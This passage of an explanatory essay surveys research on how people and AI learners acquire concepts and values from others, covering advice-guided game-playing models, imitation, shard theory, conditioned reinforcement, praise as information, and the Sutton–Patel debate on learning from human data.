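People improved as much with the model's advice as with other people's, but the model learned better from messages written by a model than from those written by people. Colas and colleagues attribute this to style. People gave general tips such as taking time to look for safe patterns, described how confused they had felt, and wrote things like "orange is like terminator". Human readers could use these remarks, but the model mostly couldn't. Comparing orange to a film character conveys in a few words a rule about how orange behaves, but only to a reader who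 already has the concept from the same culture.

About 11 per cent of the messages contained errors. In *avoidGeorge*, one message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person who read it and the model that received it both avoided green blocks for the first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times in those attempts. This is only one person, but it illustrates a general problem. Someone who obeys a false warning never gets the experience that would correct it. The Fijian women who avoid freshwater eels during pregnancy are in the same position.

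### How the model weighs advice against experience

The model works by guessing the rules of the game and revising its guesses. A complete guess, or theory, is a small computer program that specifies how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how a player scores, wins and loses. With only five kinds of object there are more than 10²⁰ possible theories. The model keeps 20 of them at a time and judges each by a form of Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence:

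P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a theory, E is the player's experience and L is the advice, in language. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The model calculates the three terms on the right as follows:

- P(T) is how plausible the theory was beforehand. The model favours simple theories, in which few kinds of object affect each other.
- P(E | T) is how well the theory predicts what has happened. The model replays its own moves 20 times in a simulation that follows the theory, and counts how often it gets the events it actually saw.
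- P(L | T) is how likely a player who believed the theory would be to write that message. A language model supplies this number.

Suppose a player gives the theory that yellow squares kill a probability of 0.25, and then reads "avoid yellow at all costs". Somebody who had played the game would write this with a probability of, say, 0.6 if yellow does kill and 0.05 if it doesn't. The two possibilities then have weights of

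yellow kills: 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15

yellow is harmless: 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375

and the probability that yellow kills rises to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.0375) = 0.8.

The same calculation can account for selective trust. If a careless writer would give the warning with a probability of 0.3 when it is true and 0.2 when it is false, the probability that it is true rises only to about 0.33. Colas and colleagues left this kind of judgement out of their model, which treats every message as coming from a player who believes it and understands the game correctly. The human players, however, had read that messages might contain mistakes.

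Experience can overturn advice quickly. Suppose the player with a belief of 0.8 that yellow kills touches a yellow square and lives, which would happen only 2 per cent of the time if yellow killed. The probability drops to 0.016/(0.016 + 0.2), or about 0.07. But a player who is 80 per cent sure that yellow kills will probably not touch it. The model has a form of curiosity that favours actions for which its 20 theories predict different results. If a warning leads all 20 to predict the same result for touching yellow, curiosity gives the model no reason to try it.

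Advice also affects which theories the model considers. The model revises its theories by changing one rule at a time, and the language model uses the message to suggest which rules to try. When the researchers removed these suggestions, the model lost about two thirds of what it had gained from advice. There are so many possible theories that advice helps more by guiding the search than by helping to judge the theories found. This result is the closest the experiment comes to showing how one person might pass an idea to another.

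Comparisons with other programs suggest that learning the rules is the hard part of these games. A version of the model that started with the correct rules solved most games in its first life. A standard reinforcement learning program, which learned from reward alone and had no theory of the game, solved no levels in ten lives. A 2024 language model playing without the rest of the system never solved more than one level per game, though current models are much stronger. Good advice mainly improves a player's transition function, the set of beliefs about what each action leads to.

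### Passing advice down ten generations

Colas and colleagues also tested whether advice could build up over generations, as in cumulative culture. They ran chains of ten model players, with no people involved. Each player had only two lives, then wrote a message for the next. Performance improved in the eight games that the first player had not already mastered. On a combined measure of speed and success that runs from 0 to 1, later generations scored 0.44 to 0.57 higher than the first.

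Those figures mean that at least three quarters of the largest gain had arrived by the second generation. The chains were therefore more like one person finishing another's half-solved puzzle than like the slow refinement of cassava processing. In some chains, later players also did worse than earlier ones. In *plaqueAttack*, a player can survive either by eliminating the attackers or by winning back damaged bases. A message that describes one strategy can keep later players from trying the other, the same narrowing effect seen in the toy experiments. Colas and colleagues suggest that learning from several teachers could reduce the problem.

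### Following an expert without understanding why

The model in these games interprets language and infers what another player believed, but people may often learn from others in simpler ways. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners that watched an expert without inferring what the expert knew or wanted. The learners searched a grid of 100 squares with walls and four possible reward sites, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. They spent ten rounds with the expert and then played ten rounds alone.

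The simulations compared two ways of using what the expert does. Decision biasing changes the learner's choice of action directly. The probability of an action is

(1 − ω) × own tendency + ω × expert's lead

where ω is the weight the learner gives to following, and the expert's lead is 1 for the move that brings the learner closest to the expert and 0 for every other move. If a learner would turn right only 20 per cent of the time, but the expert is to the right and ω is 0.5, she turns right with a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. When the expert leaves, she goes back to her own tendencies, including whatever she learned along the way.

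In value shaping, the learner adds a bonus, κ, to her estimate of an action's value each time she sees the expert take it. If κ is 5 and she values turning left at 10 and turning right at 6, seeing the expert turn right once raises her estimate for turning right to 11. The bonus remains after the expert leaves, until the learner corrects her estimate using her own results.

Some of the simulated learners stored only the values of actions. Others also learned a transition function, which let them simulate actions and update their values without taking them. The table shows how the learners performed once they were alone.

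| Change after the expert left | Decision biasing, values only | Decision biasing with a transition function | Value shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Collapsed, doing worse than a learner who never had an expert | Kept improving and overtook value shaping | Stayed at about the expert's level |
| Two rewards swapped places | Collapsed | Dropped, then recovered | Dropped as the old bonuses misled it; recovered if it had a transition function |
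| Starting points moved by one square | Collapsed | No initial drop | Dropped slightly, then recovered quickly |

An employee might fill in her pension form by copying a colleague's choices. If she only copies him, decision biasing predicts that she won't know what to choose after he leaves. If watching him has convinced her that his fund is good, value shaping predicts that she will keep choosing it, even for a while after it has become a bad choice. If she has some idea of how funds work, she can reconsider when the fees change, however she came to choose the fund.

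The learners that had a transition function also ended up with one that resembled the expert's more closely than a solitary learner's did, although the expert never explained anything. By following the expert, they reached the parts of the grid it used and learned the layout there for themselves. So a person can pick up another's beliefs about means by imitation alone, if copying leads her into the same experiences. Imitation can take the place of testimony for learning a route through a forest, but it works poorly for retirement planning, because a young worker can't follow anyone to the reward.

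Keßler and colleagues have not yet tested these predictions on people. They also never moved the walls, so the simulations don't show how the learners would cope if their actions began to lead somewhere new. An experiment with human players could remove the expert and swap two rewards at the same time. People who had only been following the expert should then lose their way altogether, while people who had taken on the expert's values should head confidently for the wrong place.

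### What a short game leaves out

A player who touches the wrong square finds out within seconds and usually has lives left, whereas someone who takes bad advice about a pension may not find out until 65, when she can't start again. The game results therefore probably understate how long a mistaken belief can last, and perhaps also how much good advice is worth. Advice helped most where the dangers were hard to guess and easy to describe, as they are in saving for old age. These conclusions extrapolate from minutes to decades, but in the investment experiment by Ridinger and colleagues, where returns were noisy, the effect of a few lines of advice persisted through thirty rounds of experience.

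The advisers were also unusually well placed to help. They had just finished the game their readers were about to play, the rules had not changed, and they earned more if their readers did well. By contrast, a grandfather who retired on a company pension is giving advice based on older rules, and a salesman may earn his commission whether or not the fund pays.

Most importantly for the claim about borrowed concepts, nobody in the experiment had to learn a new kind of idea. The instructions told players that they might win by removing all the squares of a colour, reaching a particular object or surviving for long enough. The model started with a complete vocabulary for objects, collisions and ways of winning, so advice could only help it choose among theories it could already form. The instructions also set the players' goal. The experiment is strong evidence that people can get beliefs about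 how to reach a goal from testimony, and that they then test and refine those beliefs through experience. To learn whether advice can supply a concept like retirement, researchers would need a game with a single life, a reward that arrives only at the end, and a way of preparing for it that only some players have heard of.

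## How borrowed concepts become things people want

The video game players got their goal from the instructions, but goals in ordinary life are harder to explain. A smoker can know what lung cancer is, believe that cigarettes cause it and still keep smoking. ErisApprentice, who claims that most of the concepts in long-term plans come from other people, also thinks that conscious thought rarely supplies most of our motivation. If it did, people would not find it so hard to stick to a diet. Borrowing a concept is therefore not enough to make it a goal, and theories differ on whether reward or culture supplies the rest.

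### A baby who likes juice

According to shard theory, people come to want things mostly because of reward. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in 2022 with the example of a baby who happens to get some juice in her mouth. Babies like sweet things from birth, so the taste is a reward. Her brain reinforces the thoughts and movements that led to it, such as reaching for a pouch she could see, so she is more likely to reach for a pouch the next time she sees one.

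Meanwhile, she is learning to predict the world, including where things are when they are out of sight. She can now turn round to look for the pouch or crawl to where it probably is, and finding juice strengthens the thoughts that led her to it too. Eventually she has a bundle of habits that becomes active when juice might be available and pushes her towards plans for getting it. Pope and Turner call such a bundle a shard. An older child has many shards, which compete when they push towards different plans.

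Rewards from other people work the same way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. The person gradually comes to value the friendship.

One reader of Pope and Turner's essay noticed that neuroscientists describe the brain of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, in much the same way. Different regions put in bids to mate, hunt or flee, and another region selects the strongest bid. This makes the idea of bidding more plausible. Another reader thought most of the theory's claims were true, but that researchers had already made nearly all of the true ones elsewhere.

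The theory is harder to test than the juice example suggests. One defender said that it would fail if brains did not use reinforcement learning, or if evolution had built most of the mind out of specialised modules. But a person's shards depend on her whole history of rewards, which nobody has recorded, so almost any set of values could fit. (Miller's objection from twin studies is about why people differ in their values, which is a separate matter.)

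The theory also does not easily explain why young workers want pensions, which pay out too late to reward anyone for signing the form. If reward taught a young worker to want one, the reward must have come much sooner.

### Values as concepts from the culture

Beren Millidge, who writes about neuroscience and machine learning, draws on shard theory but gives culture a much larger role. He thinks human values are mostly linguistic concepts, which people learn like other concepts, by listening to speech and learning to predict it. People often talk about right and wrong, so a child who is just trying to make sense of conversation will form concepts such as fairness and laziness, though at first she only knows what the words mean.

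People come to want what a concept describes when the concept is linked to reward. Praise and scolding attach good or bad feelings to some concepts, and the feelings spread to related ones. Millidge imagines concepts as points in a space, where those that people often mention together lie close to each other. Suppose a young woman gives "being responsible" a value of 10, and that value spreads in proportion to similarity. If the people around her talk about pensions and responsibility together, so that the similarity is 0.7, a pension gets a value of 7 before she has gained anything from one. If her friends then spend a year calling pension funds a swindle and the similarity drops to 0.2, the value falls to 2. The numbers are made up, but conversation could change what she wants in this way without any new reward.

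Millidge thinks that concepts learned from others guide people most when their basic needs are met. A starving person looks for food, but someone who is warm and fed gets few strong rewards from hour to hour, so she asks herself what she should do and answers with what her culture has taught her. Millidge calls the theory speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

Steven Byrnes objected in a comment that people who are warm and fed still care about status. He thinks people find impressing their friends rewarding by nature, like eating when hungry. Another commenter agreed that evolution must have given people strong drives of this kind, and worried that the values people put into words may just be the ones that spread well. Millidge accepted that status is directly rewarding, but replied that people pursue it by living up to whatever those around them admire. This seems right,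 and it means that a borrowed concept can guide a person's whole life without being an end in itself. For example, one man may go on a pilgrimage and another may start a company, both because they want respect.

Byrnes also doubted that words matter so much. Some words have two meanings, and people easily value one but not the other. Some people struggle to say what they value, and people differ in how much they talk to themselves in their heads. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts, which usually correspond to words but not always. This change makes the view more believable but harder to test, because examples of people valuing things they can't put into words no longer count against it.

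### Planning as a set of customs

Elias Schmied goes further than Millidge and argues that long-term planning is itself a collection of separate behaviours that people pick up from one another. He thinks a teenager finishing school looks at universities because this is normal at her age, or because it suits the kind of person she wants to be, though an observer might say she is planning for her long-term goals. Likewise, somebody who orders a cake a week ahead has learned to do so from others. Schmied says he has never thought of ordering one so early, although he likes cake too.

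Schmied uses cultural evolution to explain why people's plans work as well as they do. People who behaved in ways that happened to serve a goal were more successful and gained status, so others copied them. In a recent example, someone who wants to be a start-up founder takes on a set of habits, such as working long hours and asking for help, along with a story about pursuing a goal.

Schmied relies mainly on introspection, and other people's introspection may differ. He grants that some people do work backwards from a goal, and that people have general skills for dealing with their immediate surroundings. The apes that saved a tool overnight and the crows that picked the right tool for a device are evidence against any claim that planning needs culture, but they planned only minutes or hours ahead, and Schmied is talking about years. The theory also fits the life scripts that Danish ten-year-olds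 already knew. It fits less well with what people do when the script fails. A worker whose employer closes the pension scheme may compare three alternatives without having been shown how. One could argue that comparing prices is also a borrowed habit, but if every step of a new plan counts as borrowed, the theory no longer differs much from the ordinary view that people plan with ideas they have learned.

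### Rats that worked for a light

These writers rely mostly on examples. Rigoli and Lennon base their account on experiments and ask only about ends, specifically how a neutral outcome becomes an acquired incentive. One way is conditioned reinforcement, in which the neutral outcome regularly comes before something a person or animal already wants.

It is hard to show that an animal wants a thing itself and not what usually follows it. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes how Parkinson and colleagues did this with rats. The rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them ill, and the sugar lost its appeal. Finally, the rats got a lever that produced the cue but no food, and they pressed it repeatedly. If they had wanted the cue only as a sign of sugar, they would have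 had no reason to press the lever.

An experiment by Rescorla suggests that the link to the original reward can weaken as steps are added. Animals learned that a light came before food, and later that a tone came before the light. When the researchers made the food unappealing, the animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli concludes that the light was partly a means of getting food, while the tone, which had never come directly before food, had a value of its own. If people are similar, they could easily come to want things many steps from food or warmth, such as a pension. But nobody has tested whether animals will work for the tone after the food has lost its appeal.

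Rigoli gives a standard formula, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, for how the cue gains value:

new value = V + α(R − V)

V is the cue's current value, R is the value of the reward that follows, and α is how fast the animal learns. If R is 10 and α is 0.2, the cue's value rises from 0 to 2 after one pairing and to about 8.9 after ten. If the reward then stops, R is 0 and the cue loses a fifth of its value each time it appears. After ten appearances without reward, its value has fallen to about 1, a loss psychologists call extinction.

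Extinction may not be permanent. After an animal stops responding to a cue in one place, the response can return in another, so the cue must have kept some of its value. People's ethical values also seem to form mostly in childhood and adolescence and change little afterwards. But it's unclear whether conditioned reinforcement can explain ethical values, since the experiments used lights and sounds, and a value like "respecting tradition" is much more abstract. No one has tested Rigoli's suggestion that a person might first learn to like attending services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying her parents, because each brings approval, and then infer that what she likes is respecting tradition.

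It seems risky for animals to have evolved to want things that are useful only as means, since a rat can end up working for a light that no longer leads to food. Rigoli thinks the advantage is that such wants make decisions easier. A chess player can't calculate every line to checkmate, so she aims for something nearer, like winning a piece. A saver who simply wants to see her fund grow doesn't have to imagine her old age every time she considers buying a coat.

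### Coming to want what others want

Cultural transmission requires people to get ends from one another, and the evidence that they do is weaker. Rigoli and Lennon describe an experiment by Arenson in which some children did a task and saw a visual cue followed by a reward. Others only watched this happen to their peers, and a control group saw neither cue nor reward. Later, the first two groups were both more willing than the control group to do something that produced the cue, even with no reward.

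Rigoli and Lennon treat this as evidence that watching can create an acquired incentive. Writing alone a few months later, Rigoli is more cautious, because nobody has repeated the crucial step from the rat experiment, which would show whether the children wanted the cue itself or wanted it only because they hoped for the reward. Researchers would have to make the reward unappealing, for instance by giving the children so much of it that they got bored, and see whether they still worked for the cue.

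A person can also come to want something just because others pursue it. Rigoli and Lennon call this imitative incentive learning. Their main evidence is an experiment in which young children worked for plastic discs after seeing their peers receive them, without having seen what the peers did to get them. Rigoli argues that the children must have come to want the discs for their own sake, because they had never seen the discs lead to anything else. This is the best evidence for imitative incentive learning so far. An experimenter could strengthen it by letting the children find out that the discs can't be exchanged for anything, since any who wanted them only as a means should then lose interest.

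Rigoli reviews several other experiments, and each has a rival explanation:

- Garvert and colleagues had people choose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. The participants then made the same kind of choice for someone else, who told them each time what he or she would have preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their patience had shifted towards the other person's. They may have adopted that person's values, or the feedback may have worked as reward and punishment.
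- Najar and colleagues found that people favoured a symbol after watching somebody else choose it. But the symbols led to money, so they could have taken the other person's choice as a tip.
- Aarts and colleagues found that reading about someone who was trying to earn money made people try harder to earn it, but only if they already cared about money. This looks like a reminder of an old goal, and it counts slightly against the idea that people readily pick up new ones.

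The same doubt applies to everyday copying. If a young man copies a footballer's haircut, he may have come to like it, or he may hope it will make people like him. Rigoli and Lennon say nobody knows how often such copying creates a new end.

They also wrote that there was no evidence of other animals learning incentives by watching. In *Observing a trained demonstrator influences associative appetitive learning in rats*, rats that had watched a trained rat respond to a light behaved differently when they were trained themselves. But watching alone did not teach them to link the light with food, even when they could see the food. In *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats*, however, rats overcame blocking. They already had a good signal for their own food, but they still learned about a second one when it meant that a partner would be fed too. The effect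 remained when the researchers controlled for the sound of the extra pellet, and vanished when the partner was absent. The rats seem to have found the partner's meal rewarding in some way, but this does not show that they wanted the signal for its own sake.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns testimony, through which people learn about pensions and careers. Rigoli notes that researchers have yet to show that telling people to pursue something neutral makes them want it for itself. People may instead pursue it to please whoever told them to.

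### Why values can outlast their rewards

Rigoli and Lennon use these mechanisms to explain how a whole society's values change. A medieval French serf whose lord punished disobedience would come to value obedience by being punished himself, seeing others punished, or hearing about punishments in stories. He would also pick up this value from other serfs. Rigoli and Lennon think he was less likely to imitate nobles, because people of his time believed birth made nobles a different kind of person.

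When circumstances change, experience teaches people different lessons. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population and left the surviving peasants in a stronger position to bargain. Some historians argue that peasants then came to want freedom, which would explain their frequent revolts in the following decades. Imitation tends to preserve old values, because most of the people available to imitate still hold them. This could explain why a taboo survives after the reason for it has gone, especially if it is easy to follow.

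The theory fits these cases, but Rigoli and Lennon chose them to illustrate it, and other explanations fit too. Peasants may have always wanted freedom and revolted only when they came to believe they could win it. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what peasants wanted before the plague, and few of them left any record of it.

### Approval within seconds

Reward and culture may be compatible explanations of what people want, because much of social learning could work through reward if people find approval rewarding. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that early humans began to pass on norms this way, perhaps using only grunts and cries. Learning from consequences can be deadly, as with a poisonous mushroom, or very slow. A farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether to blame the seed, the soil, the weather or his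 technique, but an experienced neighbour can frown at the technique while the farmer is using it.

Approval could therefore solve the problem that a pension poses for shard theory. If a 25-year-old's uncle says "good for you" on the evening she signs up for one, the reward comes almost at once, and she can easily tell what it was for. Her uncle may know about old age from his own experience or from someone else's, and his praise lets her learn from that experience forty years before she could learn from her own.

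The weakness of this solution is that people learn to do what others approve of, whether or not it works. According to the paper on norms, the learner's and the teacher's interests have to be at least roughly aligned. A father has little reason to teach his child bad farming, but a salesman who is paid more for selling a particular fund may warmly praise a customer for choosing it.

Pope and Turner, Millidge and Schmied all allow that approval can play a part. The friend's smile in the shard theory example is a social reward, and Millidge says people get plenty of praise for showing the right values. When a critic of shard theory argued that people learn to cooperate because society responds to their behaviour, a defender replied that those responses probably act as rewards in the brain. Even Schmied, who calls shard theory "exactly wrong", believes long-term planning arose because people's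 rewards depend on one another's approval, which lets them learn an enormous variety of behaviour. But he rejects the idea that people learn to plan by finding out how well their plans serve their goals.

The theories disagree about which rewards matter, but they agree that reward does. They also largely agree that forming a concept doesn't require reward. The baby learns where the juice is by predicting what she will see, and Millidge's child learns what fairness is by predicting what people will say. So a woman can get the concept of a pension through social learning, from testimony, and then come to want one through reward learning, because people approve.

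Shard theorists point out that what approval teaches her may also depend on what she credits for it. If she thinks "my uncle is pleased with me", she may become keener to please him, whereas if she thinks "I'm getting my life in order", she may become keener to do that, and could carry on when her uncle is no longer around.

### Praise as a message

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that people mostly read praise as information about what is worth doing, rather than as one more reward. In one of their examples, a toddler, Maria, is struggling with a box. Her mother smiles and encourages her, then leaves, and Maria keeps trying until she gets it open. If Maria had been working for the smiles, she should have begun to lose interest when they stopped. She kept going because she took the encouragement as a sign that she was on the right track.

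A father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys could teach her one of two things. She might form a new belief about means, that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends, though she can't yet see how. Or she might come to value sharing in itself, as her father does, which would give her a new end. Either way, she would have a reason to keep sharing when he is out of the room, unlike a child who shares only to earn his praise.

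A child can also use a message to learn about things he hasn't done. Ho and colleagues describe a toddler who climbs on a chair to reach the kitchen counter, where there is a shiny knife. His mother scolds him while he is still on the chair. If he works out why, he learns to stay off the counter and to leave the knife alone too. A learner who treated the scolding purely as punishment would have no particular reason to connect it with the knife rather than the fridge.

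People give praise as though it were a message. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, participants trained a virtual dog to follow a path, and nearly all of them rewarded it for each stretch it walked in the right direction. Some of the dogs were programmed to collect as much reward as possible. They walked back along the path to earn the same rewards again, and the participants kept rewarding them. A child who tried to collect as much praise as possible would take back the toys she had shared so that she could be praised for sharing them again.

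The evidence about learners is less direct. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Cooke and colleagues in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards stopped, these children still ate more of it than children who had only been offered it. In another experiment, adults praised or scolded boys aged 8 to 11 for giving away money they had won. Two weeks later, the boys who had been praised still gave more than those who had been scolded. Four- and five-year-olds also follow their mothers' rules about toys more than two- and three-year-olds do when their mothers are absent.

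Ho and colleagues argue that ordinary reward learning can't explain this persistence, but that seems too strong. If praise regularly follows sharing, then sharing can become an acquired incentive through conditioned reinforcement, just as the cue did for the rats, and it would lose its value only gradually. Stickers also seem to have had a lasting effect, though they are an unusual kind of message. The children who earned them may also have eaten more of the vegetable and got used to the taste.

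Better evidence for the message theory is that children seem to take on a rule more fully when their parents reward and punish them mildly and infrequently. If rewards worked by building habits, more reward ought to work better, but a message doesn't need repeating so often. However, an easy-going child may both need fewer punishments and accept rules more readily, so temperament could explain the link. Ho and colleagues say that researchers have rarely tested these abilities in connection with praise and blame, and that the evidence is circumstantial.

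*Value Internalization* (2024) presents a computational model of how social rewards turn into values. It draws on a method for training AI systems in which a program learns to predict people's judgements, and those predictions then serve as its reward. A person who learned this way would have an imagined audience, and could feel approval for something nobody had seen her do. Reward and message would then be harder to distinguish, because an uncle's praise would teach her what to approve of, and her own approval would then reward her. But such predictions often fail in new situations, so she might feel approval for things her uncle would not approve of.

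### A plan that nobody will praise

Suppose the 25-year-old doubles her pension contribution. Her employer's software takes the money each month, and nobody she knows will ever find out. The theories differ on whether she will keep this up and whether she would have thought of it if nobody had ever praised or pursued anything like it. None of the papers discusses such a case, so the predictions below are extrapolations.

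| Theory | People used to praise her for saving, but no longer know about it | Nobody around her has ever praised or pursued such a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | She carries on while the habit is strong or some part of saving still rewards her | She can come to want it if she finds steps towards it rewarding |
| Conditioned reinforcement | Saving slowly loses its appeal unless it leads to something else she wants | She can come to want it if it regularly comes before something she already wants |
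| Imitative incentive learning | She carries on, especially if people like her seem to want the same thing | She does not pick up the goal |
| Praise as a message | Silence tells her nothing, so she carries on, though she may lose faith if she never sees a benefit | She has to discover its value for herself |
| Millidge | She carries on while she links saving with being responsible and her basic needs are met | She can want it if it resembles something her culture values |
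| Schmied | She carries on if saving is part of the kind of person she wants to be | She is unlikely to plan it at all |

Most of these theories would be hard to tell apart by watching one woman save. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, saving loses value each time she does it without reward, so its value fades faster if she notices it more often. If she thinks about her contribution only when the annual statement arrives, ten unrewarded occasions take ten years. Meanwhile, the software will keep making her contributions whether or not she still cares about saving.

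People sometimes stick to values when nobody is watching. Byrnes says social drives and his circumstances first led him to think it was good to act with integrity. He now feels some pull to do so even when he is sure nobody would catch him, though the pull isn't always strong enough. The Turkish children who had lessons in patience were also more patient than others when they chose anonymously, so they were probably not waiting only for praise. But they were choosing real toys, and may simply have learned that waiting brings a better reward.

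An experiment could test whether praise works as a message or a reward by varying what people can learn from it while keeping it equally pleasant. Researchers could give people an unfamiliar task and have an adviser praise some of their choices. Half would believe that the adviser knew which choices were good, and half that the adviser was reading compliments from a shuffled pile of cards. The praise would then stop, and everyone would continue in private. If praise works as a message, only the first group should keep making the praised choices. If it works only as a reward, both groups should keep making them for a while and then gradually stop.

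## The dispute over whether machines should learn from people

Engineers can build a learner, keep it away from everything people have written or done, and see which ideas it comes up with, an experiment nobody could run on a child. They can also start a learner off with a large share of everything people have written. Language models begin this way, in a stage called pretraining, where they learn to predict mostly human text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers disagree about which approach is better, and part of their disagreement is about how people learn.

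Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, is the best-known advocate of learning from experience. In September 2025 he debated it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published the interview as *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. Sutton defines experience as a lifelong stream of sensations, actions and rewards. An agent uses rewards to judge how well things are going, but it learns what its actions lead to from everything it senses. He claims that a learner has to build its concepts from this whole stream, not from reward alone, and that a language model only learns what a person would say.

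### Babies, squirrels and school

Patel suggested that children begin by imitating, for instance by trying to make the sounds their mothers make. Sutton disagreed, saying that he sees babies wave their hands and move their eyes, and that nobody shows them how to move their eyes. A baby may want to make the same sound as her mother, he argued, but she has to find out for herself what to do with her mouth. He added that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation.

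The dispute is partly about facts, and neither man is right about all of them. Good evidence supports Sutton's view of the first weeks of life, since newborns do not seem to copy faces, and Heyes argues that people have to learn to imitate. But Sutton was wrong to say that psychologists' theories of learning contain nothing like imitation, as many experiments on children who copy needless steps show.

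Sutton put the argument about muscles more carefully in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with him and a former student. He said a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not how to move her tongue to say it. Javed added that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would probably come out. They are right, and a child differs in this way from a language model, which gets examples of the exact output it has to produce. But this has little bearing on where ideas come from, because the child still gets the answer from her teacher, even though she works out the tongue movements by practice.

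When Patel asked whether school was a kind of training, Sutton replied that formal schooling is an exception and that squirrels manage without it. Schools are recent, but people also teach outside them. Aka parents, for example, guide an infant's hand on a digging stick.

### Seals under the ice

Patel then turned to Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could reason out how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to start by imitating its elders. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich compares the Netsilik Inuit with John Franklin's British expedition, whose ships froze into the ice near King William Island in 1846. The Netsilik survived the winters there by hunting seals. A hunter has to find a hole in the sea ice where seals come up to breathe, check that a seal still uses it, and cover it so that a bit of down will move when the seal arrives. Then he waits with a harpoon,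 often for hours. To cook the meat, he needs a lamp that burns seal fat, because there is no wood. Franklin's men needed these skills and had more than a year to learn them, but they all died. Illness and the number of men to feed also played a part, so their deaths are not a clean test of whether people can learn such skills by trial and error.

Sutton accepted Henrich's account but considered culture "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He and Patel then mostly disagreed about which creature to model. Sutton thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wanted to explain what people do that squirrels don't, such as getting to the moon and making semiconductors.

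Whether culture is a small thing depends on what we count. A Netsilik boy learns to see, to balance on ice and to throw mostly by doing these things, and what his elders tell him is a small addition. But Franklin's men had these skills too, and what they lacked was mostly what the boy's elders could have told them. No experiment on children could settle whether the skills or the elders' knowledge matters more to an engineer. The claim that people borrow most of their planning concepts is about the elders' knowledge, so it could be true even if Sutton is right about squirrels.

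Patel also asked how anyone learns to found a company when the payoff may take ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning, which updates the estimated value of earlier states using the estimated value of later ones. A chess player who takes a piece becomes more confident of winning, and that rise in confidence immediately rewards the move. In the same way, progress with a company rewards the steps that led to it. This explains well how a founder keeps going. But the chess player has learned over many games that extra pieces lead to wins, while most founders have never sold a company. If a founder thinks that signing a first customer brings a sale closer, she probably got that idea from other founders or from investors.

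### Imitation as a very short game

In October 2025 Patel published a longer reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. It argues that imitation learning is continuous with reinforcement learning, because predicting text is like playing a game that lasts one token. The model guesses, and its reward depends on how well it predicted the token that came next.

The mathematics mostly supports this. Suppose the next word is "harpoon", and the model gives it a probability p of 0.01. A model that learns by imitation sees the word and adjusts itself to raise the logarithm of p. A model that learns by reward guesses a word and earns a point if it is right, so its average reward is p. If ∇ stands for the adjustment that raises a quantity fastest, then

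imitation: ∇ log p

reward: ∇p = p × ∇ log p

Both adjustments go in the same direction, but the one from reward is a hundredth as large on average. The model is rewarded only when it produces "harpoon", which happens once in a hundred tries, while imitation trains it on the right word every time.

Sutton had already given the main objection in the interview, which is that a model's guess during pretraining doesn't change the text that comes next. In ordinary reward learning, an agent can try something else and see what happens. Someone who has only read about seal hunts can't find out what happens when a hunter skips a step unless somebody wrote it down. Patel accepts that predicting what a person would say is different from learning about the world directly, but thinks the useful question is whether learning to predict people helps a model learn about the world.

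Patel also concedes that when a model tries a long task and finds out only whether it succeeded, it gets about one bit of information from what may be tens of thousands of tokens. Animals learn much more from what they see along the way. Patel agrees with Sutton that machines will need some way to do this, and that language models stop learning when their training ends.

### Human data first, or experience alone

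Engineers can pretrain a program on human text and then train it with reward, or leave out the text. Reward can only strengthen something the learner already does occasionally. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and at each step only one of 50 possible moves works. A program that picks moves at random has a probability of (1/50)²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁴, of finishing, so in practice it will never earn a reward. A program that has read enough proofs to choose correctly half the time has a probability of (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. A computer can make a million attempts, and reward can then improve the program.

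A program without human data could start with one-step proofs, which it would find about once in 50 tries, and then move on to longer ones. But it would need a supply of gradually harder problems, which somebody has to provide unless the program can make its own.

Sutton's case for leaving out human data is largely historical. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods that improve with more computing power have then outperformed them. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge needn't be harmful in principle, but that in practice it always has been, perhaps because researchers become attached to it. Patel, borrowing an analogy from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, compares human text to fossil fuels, which are in limited supply but were a necessary step between the water wheels of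 1800 and solar panels.

Both sides cite programs that play Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human games, as MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) recounts. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only by playing itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. They also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but within a day the self-taught program was the stronger player.

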